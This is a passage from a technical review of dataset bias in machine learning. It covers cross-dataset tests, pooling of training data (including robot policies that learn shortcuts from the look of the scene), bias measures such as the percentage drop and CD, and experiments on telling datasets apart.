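A smaller study of a different disease found neither a clear gain nor a clear loss from training on two datasets together. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five kinds of network on three public sets of eye photographs, with 485 to 705 images each. They measured the AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random image with glaucoma above a random normal one. It averaged 0.913 when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 0.702 when they came from different ones. Networks trained on two of the datasets together scored 0.695 on the third. That is about the same as the average of two networks trained on one dataset each. It is 0.048 below the better of those two and 0.034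 above the worse.

Pooling protected against choosing a bad source but did not beat choosing a good one, a result similar to what Nguyen and colleagues found with web images. This protection has some value because nobody can know which source is the good one without labels from the new dataset. Randomly changing brightness, contrast and colour during training improved transfer more, raising the AUC on other datasets to 0.754. These averages are rough because the datasets were small and there were only three random seeds, and the gains and losses from pooling varied between the three test sets.

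Pooling X-rays without labels worked better in *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026). The researchers trained an encoder on unlabelled X-rays from two collections, then froze it and trained a linear pneumonia classifier on labelled X-rays from a single source. The multi-site encoder raised the AUC by about 0.095 on a collection left out of both steps. This is plausibly because no step combined labels from several hospitals, so the hospital could not become a clue to the disease. The encoder still gained from seeing more kinds of X-ray.

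### Robots trained on many small datasets

Some of the clearest recent evidence on pooling datasets comes from robotics. No single laboratory can record enough demonstrations, so researchers combine datasets from many robots and places, each with its own cameras, furniture and tasks. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known collection, has more than a million recorded episodes.

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues examined control models, called policies, trained on this collection. In a simulated copy of one laboratory's scene, they told three of the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from that laboratory's dataset. All three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke instead, a task that occurs only in a different dataset. The policies had apparently learned to choose the task from the look of the scene and ignore the instruction.

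The explanation starts from two datasets that are harmless by themselves. Let u be what matters for the task, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v what does not, such as the camera angle. Suppose u and v are independent within each dataset, but the datasets share no tasks and no camera angles. In the pool, the angle reveals the dataset, and the dataset narrows down the task. Xing and colleagues measure this link by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when u and v are independent and 1 when each determines the other. For an equal mixture of two such datasets it is

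$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4}, \qquad C = H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2),$$

where H(u_i) and H(v_i) are the entropies of the two variables in dataset i, which measure their variety in bits. With one task and one angle per dataset, C is 0 and the link is as strong as possible. With four equally common tasks and four angles in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third. Yet the camera angle still reveals which dataset an episode came from, and that is worth one bit however varied the datasets are. Variety only makes the clue a smaller part of what a policy must know to choose the task. To weaken the clue itself, the datasets have to overlap.

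Simulated experiments by Xing and colleagues supported this. They built pairs of datasets in which each range of camera angles went with its own object positions, then tested policies on the opposite combinations. When the ranges were narrow and far apart, all three policies failed every time. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together led to some successes. But when they raised the number of angles from two to ten and gave each task its own angle, one policy's success fell to zero, because the angle now identified the task exactly.

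They repeated the test with a real robot arm and π0, a policy already trained on a large amount of robot data. In the fine-tuning data, one camera was always paired with one object and instruction, and the other camera with a different object and instruction.

| Data for fine-tuning | Success on new combinations | Degree of shortcut use, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate datasets | 0.20 | 0.60 |
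| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0.75 | 0 |
| The same two, plus generated images from the other camera's angle | 0.55 | 0.15 |

Adding the third object helped, although it appeared in neither test, because it gave the two datasets something in common. These small experiments used few objects. They show that such shortcuts can arise and that overlapping data can remove them, but not which shortcuts policies learn from all of Open X-Embodiment. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) states that more data reduces the problem only if it adds the relevant kind of variation.

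Pooling can still be much better than having no extra data. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, trained policies on successively larger data mixtures, then fine-tuned them for two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and RoboCasa. The table shows the share of tasks completed. The LIBERO results are from fine-tuning with the vision-language part of the model kept fixed.

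| Data before fine-tuning | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 45.1% |
| Parts of Open X-Embodiment | 77.3% | 54.7% |
| + data from other real robots | 73.8% | 48.8% |
| + simulated robots | 72.1% | 49.6% |
| + demonstrations recorded as joint movements | 75.1% | 50.0% |

The initial pool improved results by about 10 points on both benchmarks, and no larger mixture did as well. On a real robot, every pre-trained policy clearly beat the one trained from scratch, but adding the simulated data worsened performance on several tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between dissimilar robots. Another possible cause is that each new source reduced the amount of training on the best one. Their training schedule covers about 60 million samples and the full mixture has about 180 million, so this would have happened if every mixture had the same schedule.

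*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) provides direct evidence of interference. Training changes a model's weights in the direction, given by the gradient, that improves its results on the current examples. The directions for different robots pointed against each other more often as the share of poor demonstrations rose. Robots whose directions agreed with the others' gained from joint training and those in conflict lost, with a correlation of 0.815 between agreement and gain.

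The proportions of a training mixture can matter as much as the data in it. According to *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), the ReMix method learned how heavily to weight each part of Open X-Embodiment. Its weights beat equal weighting by more than 40% and expert-chosen weights by more than 20%, without any new data.

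## Testing a model on datasets it was not trained on

Ordinary test images share the biases of the training images, so the obvious way to check for bias is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another that contains the same kind of object. In 2011 Torralba and Efros found virtually no papers that did this, and they called this the biggest warning sign that something was wrong with the datasets of the time.

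### The 2011 experiment

Torralba and Efros used SUN09, LabelMe, PASCAL VOC 2007, ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC. They chose cars and people because all six datasets had bounding boxes for both, which made it possible to test detection as well as classification. The experiment had four steps:

1. They drew training sets of the same size from each dataset. For classification this meant 500 images with the object and 2,000 without, and for detection 100 boxes with it and 1,000 without. The smallest datasets could not supply more.
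2. They trained a standard recogniser on each set. The classifier was an SVM that can draw curved boundaries between classes, working on counts of typical image patches. The detector was a linear SVM working on edge directions, a design that Dalal and Triggs had introduced in 2005.
3. They tested every recogniser on all six datasets, with 50 positives and 1,000 negatives for classification and 10 positives and 20,000 negatives for detection.
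4. They ran each test 20 times and averaged the results.

This part of the table shows average precision for car classification, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores for models tested on the dataset they were trained on are in bold, and random guessing would score about 5.

| Trained on | Tested on SUN09 | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | Average on the five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
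| SUN09 | **28.2** | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | **35.2** | 43.9 | 44.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 36.0 | **57.4** | 52.3 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 33.1 | **96.9** | 26.7 |

Averaged over all six datasets, classifiers scored 53.4 on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on the others. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7. Torralba and Efros remark that a loss as large as the average one would turn a winner of the PASCAL competition into one of its worst entries. The classifier trained on the test dataset usually did best, but the ImageNet classifier slightly beat the PASCAL classifier on PASCAL's cars.

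The other three tasks gave similar results:

| Task | Average score at home | Average score elsewhere | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car classification | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |
| Car detection | 72.4 | 44.8 | 38% |
| Person classification | 43.7 | 23.4 | 47% |
| Person detection | 71.1 | 45.6 | 36% |

The paper also reports a 48% drop for car detection, but this is a misprint. Its own averages give 38%, so performance dropped clearly less for detection than for classification.

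### What the percentage drop measures

Let s_ij be the score of a model trained on dataset i and tested on dataset j, and let k be the number of datasets. Torralba and Efros computed the drop for dataset i along a row of their table:

$$\text{drop}_i = \frac{s_{ii} - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} s_{ij}}{s_{ii}} .$$

Comparing a classifier's score on its own dataset with its average score on others mixes the effect of dataset bias with how easy the other test sets are. The person classifier trained on PASCAL scored 20.7 on PASCAL and averaged 27.1 on the other datasets, an apparent gain of 31%. The one trained on ImageNet had an apparent gain of 63%. But people are very easy to find in Caltech-101 and MSRC, where the PASCAL classifier scored 48.3 and 50.5. On SUN09, LabelMe and ImageNet it scored only 11 to 14.

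It is fairer to keep the test set fixed and compare models trained on different datasets. On PASCAL's people, the five classifiers trained elsewhere averaged 13.2, compared with 20.7 for the one trained on PASCAL, a drop of 36% instead of the apparent gain. For SUN09's cars, the drop is 62% on a fixed test set but only 30% along the row, where the SUN09 classifier is tested on other datasets. The row understates the drop because SUN09's cars are the hardest in the experiment, so every other test set is easier.

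The choice affects which datasets look most biased but not the averages over all six, since both methods average the same 30 cross-dataset scores. The fall from 53.4 to 27.5 is therefore the same with either method.

The same problem appears in recent medical work. When Rahman and colleagues tested glaucoma classifiers on the two datasets they were not trained on, the AUC of those trained on ACRIMA fell by 0.317, and that of those trained on RIM-ONE DL fell by 0.256. But both groups scored about the same on the unfamiliar datasets (0.681 and 0.675). The drop was larger for ACRIMA because its classifiers scored 0.998 on its own test images, which may only mean that those images are easy.

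Neural object detectors show both the real drop and the apparent gain. Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained the same type of detector on four datasets. COCO and Objects365 cover everyday scenes, and Cityscapes and BDD100K contain driving scenes. On a scale from 0 to 1, average precision was about 0.32 at home and 0.12 elsewhere. The detector trained on Objects365 scored 0.198 at home and 0.286 on COCO, an apparent gain of 44%, but the detector trained on COCO scored 0.376 there. (These figures follow the headings of the results table. The paper's discussion reads the table with training and test sets swapped, which contradicts its own abstract.)

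Chakraborty and colleagues also checked how much of the loss came from differences in category names. They scored the detectors only on classes that both datasets contain, and then again after replacing each predicted label with the most similar class name in the test dataset. This raised the cross-dataset scores by only 0.01 to 0.04, so differences in names explain little of the loss.

### Choosing the baseline

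Even on a fixed test set, a model trained on the same dataset as the test set is not always the right standard of comparison. *WOODS* (2022), which introduces benchmarks for time-series data, warns that this comparison can make the gap look larger than any model could close, so it compares against a model trained on a mixture of both datasets instead.

The cars and motorbikes of the previous section show how the two baselines differ. On dataset A, a classifier trained on A follows the background and scores 90%, while one trained on B follows the object and scores 80%, so the gap is 10 points with the home-trained baseline. A classifier trained on an equal mixture of the two also scores 80% on A, so the mixed baseline gives no gap. The 10 points came from the background shortcut, which works only in A. On dataset B, a classifier trained on A scores 50% and both baselines score 80%, so the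 gap is 30 points with either one.

The mixed baseline, however, requires labelled training examples from the test dataset, and its result can depend on the proportions of the mixture. I would not call the home-trained baseline wrong when the question is how much A's own scores overstate a model's performance, since the 10 points are then what one wants to find.

A related problem arises when researchers judge how well models hold up on new data after controlling for accuracy on a single home test set, as Nguyen and colleagues did with ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC and reached contradictory conclusions depending on which dataset the home test set came from. It proposes controlling for accuracy on both test sets.

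### The CD measure

Tommasi and colleagues had a different objection to the percentage drop. A 75% drop from a score of 100 does not mean the same as a 75% drop from a score of 25, but the percentage hides this. They proposed the cross-dataset measure

$$\text{CD} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{Self} - \text{Mean Others})/100}},$$

where Self is the home score and Mean Others is the average score on the other datasets. A CD above 0.5 means that the model does better at home. The two drops in their example give 0.68 and 0.55.

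They describe the bias as more significant the closer CD comes to 1, but CD never gets close to 1. Scores run from 0 to 100, so the difference lies between −100 and 100, and CD lies between 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Within that range, CD is roughly 0.5 plus the difference divided by 400. A CD of 0.57 looks close to the no-bias value of 0.5 but corresponds to a loss of about 28 points.

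Evaluating a new method with CD can reverse the conclusion about whether it is better. Tommasi and colleagues trained classifiers for 40 kinds of object, once with older hand-designed features and once with DeCAF features from a neural network. The table gives the share of images classified correctly on the training dataset and the average share on the other two.

| Trained on | Features | Home | Elsewhere | Drop | CD |
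|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | Older | 25.2% | 12.2% | 51.5% | 0.53 |
| Caltech-256 | Neural network | 73.2% | 38.1% | 47.9% | 0.58 |
| SUN | Older | 13.6% | 7.9% | 42.1% | 0.51 |
| SUN | Neural network | 30.1% | 22.3% | 25.9% | 0.52 |

The neural-network features reduced dataset bias as measured by the percentage drop, but increased it as measured by CD. Neither measure shows that the classifier's accuracy on other datasets roughly tripled, which matters more to anyone who wants to use it on new images. CD does account for the size of the score on the classifier's own dataset, but the difference in points does so just as well and is easier to read, and giving both raw scores is better still.

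CD also has the problem of averaging along a row. Tommasi and colleagues take a value below 0.5 as a sign that the model is unreliable even on its own dataset. Their car classifier trained on PASCAL with neural-network features was such a case. It scored 14.5 on PASCAL's cars, while classifiers trained on the three other datasets scored between 27 and 44. They blame images that contain several objects, since a photograph labelled "person" may count as "not car" even if it contains a car. But the 2011 person classifier trained on PASCAL also has a CD below 0.5, even though it was the best of all six on PASCAL's people.

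### What an outside example is worth

A drop in score does not tell a team how many more images it would need to make up for the loss. Torralba and Efros therefore trained car detectors on growing numbers of examples. Let AP_ij(n) be the average precision of a detector trained on n examples from dataset i and tested on dataset j. They defined the sample value α by

$$AP_{jj}(n) = AP_{ij}(n/\alpha),$$

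so n home examples are worth as much as n/α outside ones. They estimated α from a plot of average precision against the logarithm of n, as the sideways shift that brings the curve for the outside dataset onto the curve for the home dataset.

| One car from | In SUN09 cars | In LabelMe cars | In PASCAL cars | In ImageNet cars | In Caltech-101 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0 |
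| LabelMe | 0.41 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0 |
| PASCAL | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| Caltech-101 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.28 | 1 |

A training example from another dataset is always worth less than one from the dataset used for testing. Torralba and Efros note that this need not be so in theory, and they attribute it to the strong biases of actual datasets. The values also depend on the direction of transfer. A SUN09 car is worth 0.72 PASCAL cars when testing on PASCAL, but a PASCAL car is worth only 0.29 SUN09 cars when testing on SUN09.

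Suppose that a team has 1,250 PASCAL cars and wants to improve average precision on PASCAL by a modest 10%. Performance grows only with the logarithm of the data, so this takes about ten times as many examples, or 12,500 PASCAL cars. A LabelMe car is worth 0.26 PASCAL cars, so the team would need about 48,000 LabelMe cars (12,500/0.26), which Torralba and Efros round to 50,000. If the team keeps its PASCAL cars, it still needs about 43,000 LabelMe cars. That assumes a LabelMe car is worth the same when PASCAL cars are already in the training set. Torralba and Efros tested this and found that the value of added examples quickly approached the values in the table.

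They also averaged each column into a "basket of currencies", which came to between 0.41 and 0.58 for every dataset except Caltech-101. These averages include the home dataset's own value of 1, and without it they fall to between 0.26 and 0.47. The lower averages give even stronger support to their verdict that existing datasets are "better than nothing, but not by much" for real-world use.

A single value α makes sense only if the two learning curves have the same shape. In the 2011 data they did, as log(1 − AP) fell in a straight line against log n, with no sign of levelling off. Torralba and Efros noted that different datasets might be expected to level off at different points, and *-CFQ* (2020), a study of a language task that requires combining familiar parts in new ways, found that they did. The researchers kept the number of home examples fixed, made sure that these supplied at least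 half of what the model processed in training, and added more and more examples from related datasets. The extra data helped in most cases, but the more distant the related dataset was, the more slowly the error fell and the higher the level at which it stopped falling, after which further outside examples had no value.

*Predicting data value before collection* (2025) gives a formula for this decline, under the assumption that the differences between the two sources are random. If a team already has n₂ examples from an outside source, one more is worth about

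$$\frac{1}{(\sigma n_2 + 1)^2}$$

home examples, where σ measures how far the outside source departs from the target. Adding these values up gives n₂/(σn₂ + 1), which can never exceed 1/σ. With σ = 0.001, the first outside example is worth almost a full home example and the thousandth about a quarter of one, and no number of them can replace more than 1,000 home examples. The formula also shows when to stop buying. If outside examples cost a hundredth as much as home examples, they are the better purchase until their value falls to a hundredth, which happens at 9,000.

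The value can also rise. *Hand2Robot* (2026) trained robots on three household tasks, using recordings of human hands as the outside data:

| Robot demonstrations per task | Human demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 48.3% |
| 20 | 50 | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100 | 80.0% |
| 60 | 0 | 81.7% |
| 0 | 100 | 8.3% |

The 100 human demonstrations helped about as much as 40 extra robot ones, so each was worth roughly 0.4 of a robot demonstration. But the second 50 helped far more than the first 50, and without any robot demonstrations the human ones were almost useless. The experiment is small and the exact figures could easily be off, but a gap between 8.3% and 80% is hard to explain by chance. The value of outside data can therefore depend on also having some data from the target domain.

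### Bad datasets or weak algorithms?

Torralba and Efros raise an objection to their own conclusion. The datasets may be fine, and the recognisers may be so poor that they learn peculiarities of a dataset instead of the object. People also learn to see in a limited environment with many local biases, yet they cope well with new places.

They reply that the algorithms are not entirely to blame, "at least not yet", citing their example of the racing car and the family saloon. This is a good answer when two datasets define the category differently, but a weaker one when the datasets agree on the labels and differ only in the photographs, since a better algorithm might then handle the difference.

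The example with cars and motorbikes suggests a stronger reply. Nothing in dataset A indicates that the background will stop predicting the label in B. A learner that prefers the object must get that preference from somewhere else, such as a built-in assumption or other data, which people gather over a lifetime.

Later work has tested the objection by changing the algorithm. Tommasi and colleagues trained a car classifier on MSRCORID and tested it on ETH80, where the cars are toys. It scored 9.7 with the older features and 93.8 with neural-network features. The same change raised the cow classifier's score only from 2.4 to 10.4. Tommasi and colleagues suggest in the published version of their paper that cars improved more because the network had learned its features from 1,000 classes of images, which included cars but not cows. If that is right, much of the gain on cars came from extra data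 rather than a better algorithm.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) trained three very different kinds of model (logistic regression, boosted decision trees and a recurrent neural network) on one hospital's patients and tested them on another's. Changing the training hospital usually lowered the AUC but occasionally raised it, in one case by 0.06. The changes for the trees correlated at 0.76 with those for logistic regression and at 0.47 with those for the neural network. The choice of hospitals therefore affected all three in a similar way, though the 0.47 correlation means the algorithm may also have mattered considerably.

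The clearest experiment keeps the algorithm fixed and changes the data. Many researchers had taken CLIP's success on drawings and paintings as proof that it could handle kinds of image it had not been trained on. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, doubted this, because CLIP's training images from the web include many drawings. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and similar renditions, and used it to extract 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions from LAION. They also removed stray images from the test sets, several of which contained both kinds. Then they trained the same CLIP network on different mixtures of the same total size:

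| Training images (57 million in all) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP's apparent ability to go beyond its training data on these tests came mostly from drawings in that data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models trained only on photographs with models trained on ordinary mixtures of web images. The photograph-only models reached only about 40% of the others' accuracy on most sets of renditions. This held from 4 million to 57 million training images, so more photographs alone did not close the gap.

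Photographs still helped, since models that started with more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. In practice, where these models work has depended on their training data, but the algorithm may also be at fault, because a child can recognise a drawn cat after seeing far fewer than 13 million drawings.

### Six large modern datasets

Liu and He repeated the cross-dataset test with YFCC, CC (Conceptual Captions), DataComp, WIT (images from Wikipedia), LAION and ImageNet. These datasets have no labelled task in common, so Liu and He used MoCo v3, a method that learns without labels. It makes two altered copies of each image and trains a network to pick out one copy's match from among copies of other images. The loss measures how badly the network does this, so lower is better. Liu and He trained one network on each dataset and another on an equal mixture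 of all six, keeping the total number of images the same.

For each test set, the table compares the home network with the mixture and with the best and worst of the five networks trained on a different dataset.

| Tested on | Home network | Equal mixture | Best of the five others | Worst of the five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 1.761 | 1.940 | 1.941 (ImageNet) | 2.332 (LAION) |
| CC | 1.759 | 1.841 | 1.891 (DataComp) | 2.202 (YFCC) |
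| DataComp | 1.772 | 1.822 | 1.787 (LAION) | 2.668 (YFCC) |
| WIT | 1.742 | 1.915 | 2.012 (CC) | 2.236 (LAION) |
| LAION | 1.779 | 1.847 | 1.801 (DataComp) | 2.764 (YFCC) |
| ImageNet | 1.742 | 1.860 | 1.970 (CC) | 2.097 (LAION) |

On every test set, the network trained on the same dataset did best. The networks' losses on their own datasets are all between 1.74 and 1.78, so the six test sets are about equally hard and the problem with row averages hardly arises. DataComp and LAION are nearly interchangeable, as expected, since both consist of web images filtered with CLIP. The network trained on YFCC's Flickr photographs did worst on the other datasets.

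The equal mixture did not come first on any test set, but it came second or third on all six and had the best average (1.871, with the CC network next at 1.912). Liu and He suggest that combining datasets may be a simple way to reduce dataset bias. Their experiment only partly supports this, because the mixture contained images from all six datasets and was never tested on an unseen one, while the average for each single-dataset network includes five datasets it was not trained on.

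It is also unclear how much these gaps matter for recognition, since a network with a higher loss at matching altered copies does not necessarily make more mistakes in recognizing cars. Liu and He repeated the test with masked autoencoding, another label-free method, in which a network fills in hidden parts of an image. The ordering was the same but the gaps were much smaller. On YFCC, for example, the home network had a loss of 0.419 and the worst of the networks trained on other data had a loss of 0.429. On DataComp, the home network, the LAION network and the network trained on the mixture all had a loss of 0.306.

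## Telling datasets apart, and what that shows

A cross-dataset test needs a category that the datasets share, but many large collections have no labels in common. Dataset classification needs no shared labels, because it trains a model to predict which of several datasets each image came from. Torralba and Efros introduced the task in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset".

### The reasoning behind the test

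If several datasets were unbiased samples of the same visual world, an image would give no hint of its source, and no model could do better than guessing on new images. For K datasets of equal size with image distributions p_1, …, p_K, the highest accuracy that any classifier can reach is

$$a^* = \frac{1}{K}\int \max_i\, p_i(x)\,dx .$$

This equals 1/K if the distributions are identical and rises towards 1 as they stop overlapping. For two datasets A and B it becomes

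$$a^* = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{TV}(P_A, P_B),$$

where d_TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the shares that any one kind of image has in the two datasets. If 70% of A's images and 30% of B's show outdoor scenes, the distance is at least 0.4.

At least one of the two datasets must lie half this distance or more from the visual world, so if a classifier tells them apart with accuracy a, that dataset is at least a − ½ away. At 85% accuracy, some kind of image must be over- or under-represented in that dataset by at least 35 percentage points.

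A classifier's accuracy at telling datasets apart does not show which kind of image accounts for the difference or whether the difference matters for recognition. Low accuracy is little evidence that the datasets are alike, because the classifier may be too weak to find a difference.

### Twelve datasets in 2011

Torralba and Efros drew 1,000 training images from each of 12 datasets and trained a linear SVM to identify which dataset an image came from. They tested it on 300 images from each dataset and repeated the experiment 20 times. The best of the four kinds of features they tried gave 39% accuracy, compared with 8% by chance. Accuracy was still rising as they added training images, so 39% probably understates how different the datasets were.

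The classifier tended to confuse datasets of whole scenes with one another and datasets of single objects with one another, and it often mistook Caltech-101 for its successor, Caltech-256.

Torralba and Efros admit that much of this could come from the datasets' different goals, since some makers wanted city streets and others countryside, and some wanted professional photographs and others snapshots. To allow for this, they repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images of five datasets. The classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

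Tommasi and colleagues ran the test on 12 collections, several of which were also used in 2011, and found that features from a neural network separated them much better than older features did. ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Bing (images from the search engine) were the hardest to distinguish. Collections photographed in a laboratory were easy to identify with any features.

### Datasets from the web

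Liu and He chose datasets that should have been hard to tell apart, because their creators meant them to be large and general. They trained a modern convolutional network on a million images each from YFCC, CC and DataComp. It correctly identified the source dataset for 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

They then tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from their six. Accuracy was above 80% for 16 of them. The other four scored between 62.8% and 72.1%, and these are the four combinations that contain both DataComp and LAION. A classifier that always recognised the third dataset but guessed between DataComp and LAION would score 67%, so the network could barely tell the two CLIP-filtered sets apart.

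People found the task hard. Twenty volunteers, all with a machine learning background, each classified 100 images from YFCC, CC and DataComp by source dataset. They could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, but averaged 45.4% accuracy. A network with 7,000 parameters, about 0.03% as many as a ResNet-50, reached 72.4%.

To rule out the possibility that the procedure itself produces high scores, Liu and He drew three "datasets" at random from YFCC alone. With up to 10,000 images in each, a network could memorise which image belonged where and score 100% on its training images, but it got only about 33% of new images right, no better than guessing. With 100,000 images in each, training failed. On the real datasets, more training images raised the accuracy on new ones.

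Liu and He also tested whether the network relied on traces such as compression or colour processing. They altered the training and test images in the same way and retrained the network. Accuracy was 80.2% with strong colour changes, 75.1% with heavy noise, 78.1% with heavy blur, and 68.4% with images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network did not rely mainly on such traces.

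### Which properties identify a dataset

Boya Zeng, Yida Yin and Zhuang Liu took this approach further in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024). They converted the images into forms that keep only some of their information, and trained a new classifier on each form. They used YFCC, CC and DataComp and trained for less time than Liu and He, so their score on unaltered images was 82.0%.

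| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Image compressed and rebuilt by a neural network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only | 70.4% |
| Map of object types, such as wall or sky | 69.8% |
| Long written description | 66.1% |
| One-sentence description | 63.8% |
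| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| New image generated from the one-sentence description | 58.1% |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

These scores overlap and cannot be added up, since an outline may reveal the object and an object may suggest the colours. But each score well above 33% shows that the datasets differ in a property that survives the conversion.

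Accuracy fell by less than five points on the rebuilt images, which Zeng and colleagues took as a sign that compression and similar traces mattered less than content. That inference is shaky, because a rebuilt image can still be as blurred as the original. The descriptions written by a language model are better evidence, because text cannot contain the images' pixel patterns, although a description might occasionally mention that a picture is blurry. The generated images support the same conclusion, since one image generator made them for all three datasets.

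The descriptions also show that YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, and that its images contain the most kinds of object. DataComp has many single products, logos and plain backgrounds, while CC falls between the two. Zeng and colleagues suggest that DataComp's filters partly explain the difference, because they favoured images resembling ImageNet's, which tend to show one main object.

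Generated images can inherit these differences. When Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each dataset, a classifier correctly identified which generator had made an image 77.6% of the time.

### The dispute over image resolution

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) questioned whether networks tell datasets apart by what the pictures show, since a tiny network does this far better than people. One clue they found was the images' original size. Most images about 100 pixels across came from DataComp, while CC was more common at about 640 pixels. Programs usually resize every image to 224 by 224 pixels before training, but resizing leaves traces of the original size. For example, an image enlarged from 100 pixels is smoother than one reduced from 640.

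They trained three kinds of network on 10,000 images from each of the same three datasets, and ran several tests:

- They gave the trained networks computer-generated textures that showed nothing. The networks assigned 75% to 83% of the 100-pixel textures to DataComp and 49% to 57% of the 640-pixel ones to CC.
- They reduced every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to 224, to weaken the traces of the original size. One network's accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9%, and the others fell by 13 and 18 points.
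- They reduced each image to 224 by 224 pixels, enlarged it to its original size and subtracted the original. Networks trained on what remained scored 88% to 89%, higher than on the images themselves.

The textures are convincing evidence that the networks had learned to use resolution, but they do not show how much the networks rely on it when a picture also has recognisable content. The other two tests do not separate resolution from content. Reducing an image to 112 pixels removes real detail as well as traces of resizing. The image left after subtraction is strongest along edges and in fine textures, so it also contains a rough sketch of the scene. Zeng and colleagues had already reached 73% with outlines alone.

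Resolution also cannot easily explain why accuracy kept rising with more training data. Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest that a larger sample gives the network a better estimate of each dataset's mixture of sizes. But they show that a sample of 2,000 images reproduces CC's mixture almost exactly, whereas the accuracy of Liu and He's network rose from 72.4% with 10,000 images per dataset to 84.7% with a million.

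Saleknia and Sabokrou propose measuring differences in content alone by sorting images without dataset labels. They turned each image into an embedding with DINOv2, compressed the embeddings to 20 numbers and grouped them into three clusters. They then paired clusters with datasets in whichever way gave the most matches. Only 47.0% of the images fell in the cluster paired with their own dataset. With five datasets the figure was 31.5%, compared with 20% by chance. The same method worked well on object categories, matching 81.8% of images to the correct class in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

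Clustering was also much less sensitive to resolution than a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings. After a neural network sharpened and enlarged DataComp images, the clusters did not separate the originals from the enlarged versions at all, with a score of 50.0%. The linear classifier told them apart 76.6% of the time.

Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content between datasets, but their clustering score probably understates those differences. Clusters follow the largest differences among images, which may not be the differences between datasets. Suppose two datasets each contain half indoor and half outdoor photographs, but one always shows people and the other always shows products. If the embeddings differ most between indoors and outdoors, two clusters will match the datasets only half the time, although anyone could identify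 the dataset from the subject.

More clusters could reveal such a difference. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried up to ten, and the normalised mutual information between clusters and datasets stayed between 0.06 and 0.09. This weakens the objection, but ten clusters are few for images of almost everything people photograph.

The embeddings contain more information about the source than the clusters do. A linear classifier trained on them identified the correct dataset 66.9% of the time, twice the chance rate. That figure may overstate differences in content, because the embeddings also retain traces of image resolution. But it is close to the 64% to 66% that Zeng and colleagues got from written descriptions, which contain almost no such traces and omit much of what a picture shows.

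The evidence therefore suggests that traces of image size inflate the scores of 84% and above, but that the datasets also differ considerably in content. Saleknia and Sabokrou also found that, among the images their clusters matched correctly, CC's mostly showed people or indoor scenes, DataComp's were mostly commercial, and YFCC's were mostly outdoor views.

### Why separability does not predict a drop in recognition

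A difference in image size is still dataset bias in the formal sense, because P_D differs from P_W, but it may not harm a model trained to recognise cars. For example, if someone saves a copy of a dataset with stronger compression, a classifier might tell the copy from the original almost perfectly, while a car recogniser trained on the original loses little or nothing on the copy. The opposite can also happen. If two datasets differ only in their labels, nobody can tell which one an image came from, yet a model trained on one may do worse on the other.

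In experiments by Tommasi and colleagues, a dataset classifier almost never confused ETH80 with MSRCORID. With neural-network features, car classifiers transferred well between the two datasets, but cow classifiers did not. The datasets were equally easy to tell apart in both cases, so separability could not have predicted both results.

The bound of Ben-David and colleagues is only an upper limit on error, so a recogniser may still do well on a dataset that is easy to tell apart from its training data. How much accuracy it loses depends on whether it uses the properties that differ. Separability is more worrying when datasets are pooled for training, because the model can use an image's source as a clue to its label, as happened with X-rays from several hospitals.

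The two kinds of test can also agree. DataComp and LAION, the hardest pair for Liu and He's network to tell apart, were also nearly interchangeable as training sets.

### Brain scans and chest X-rays

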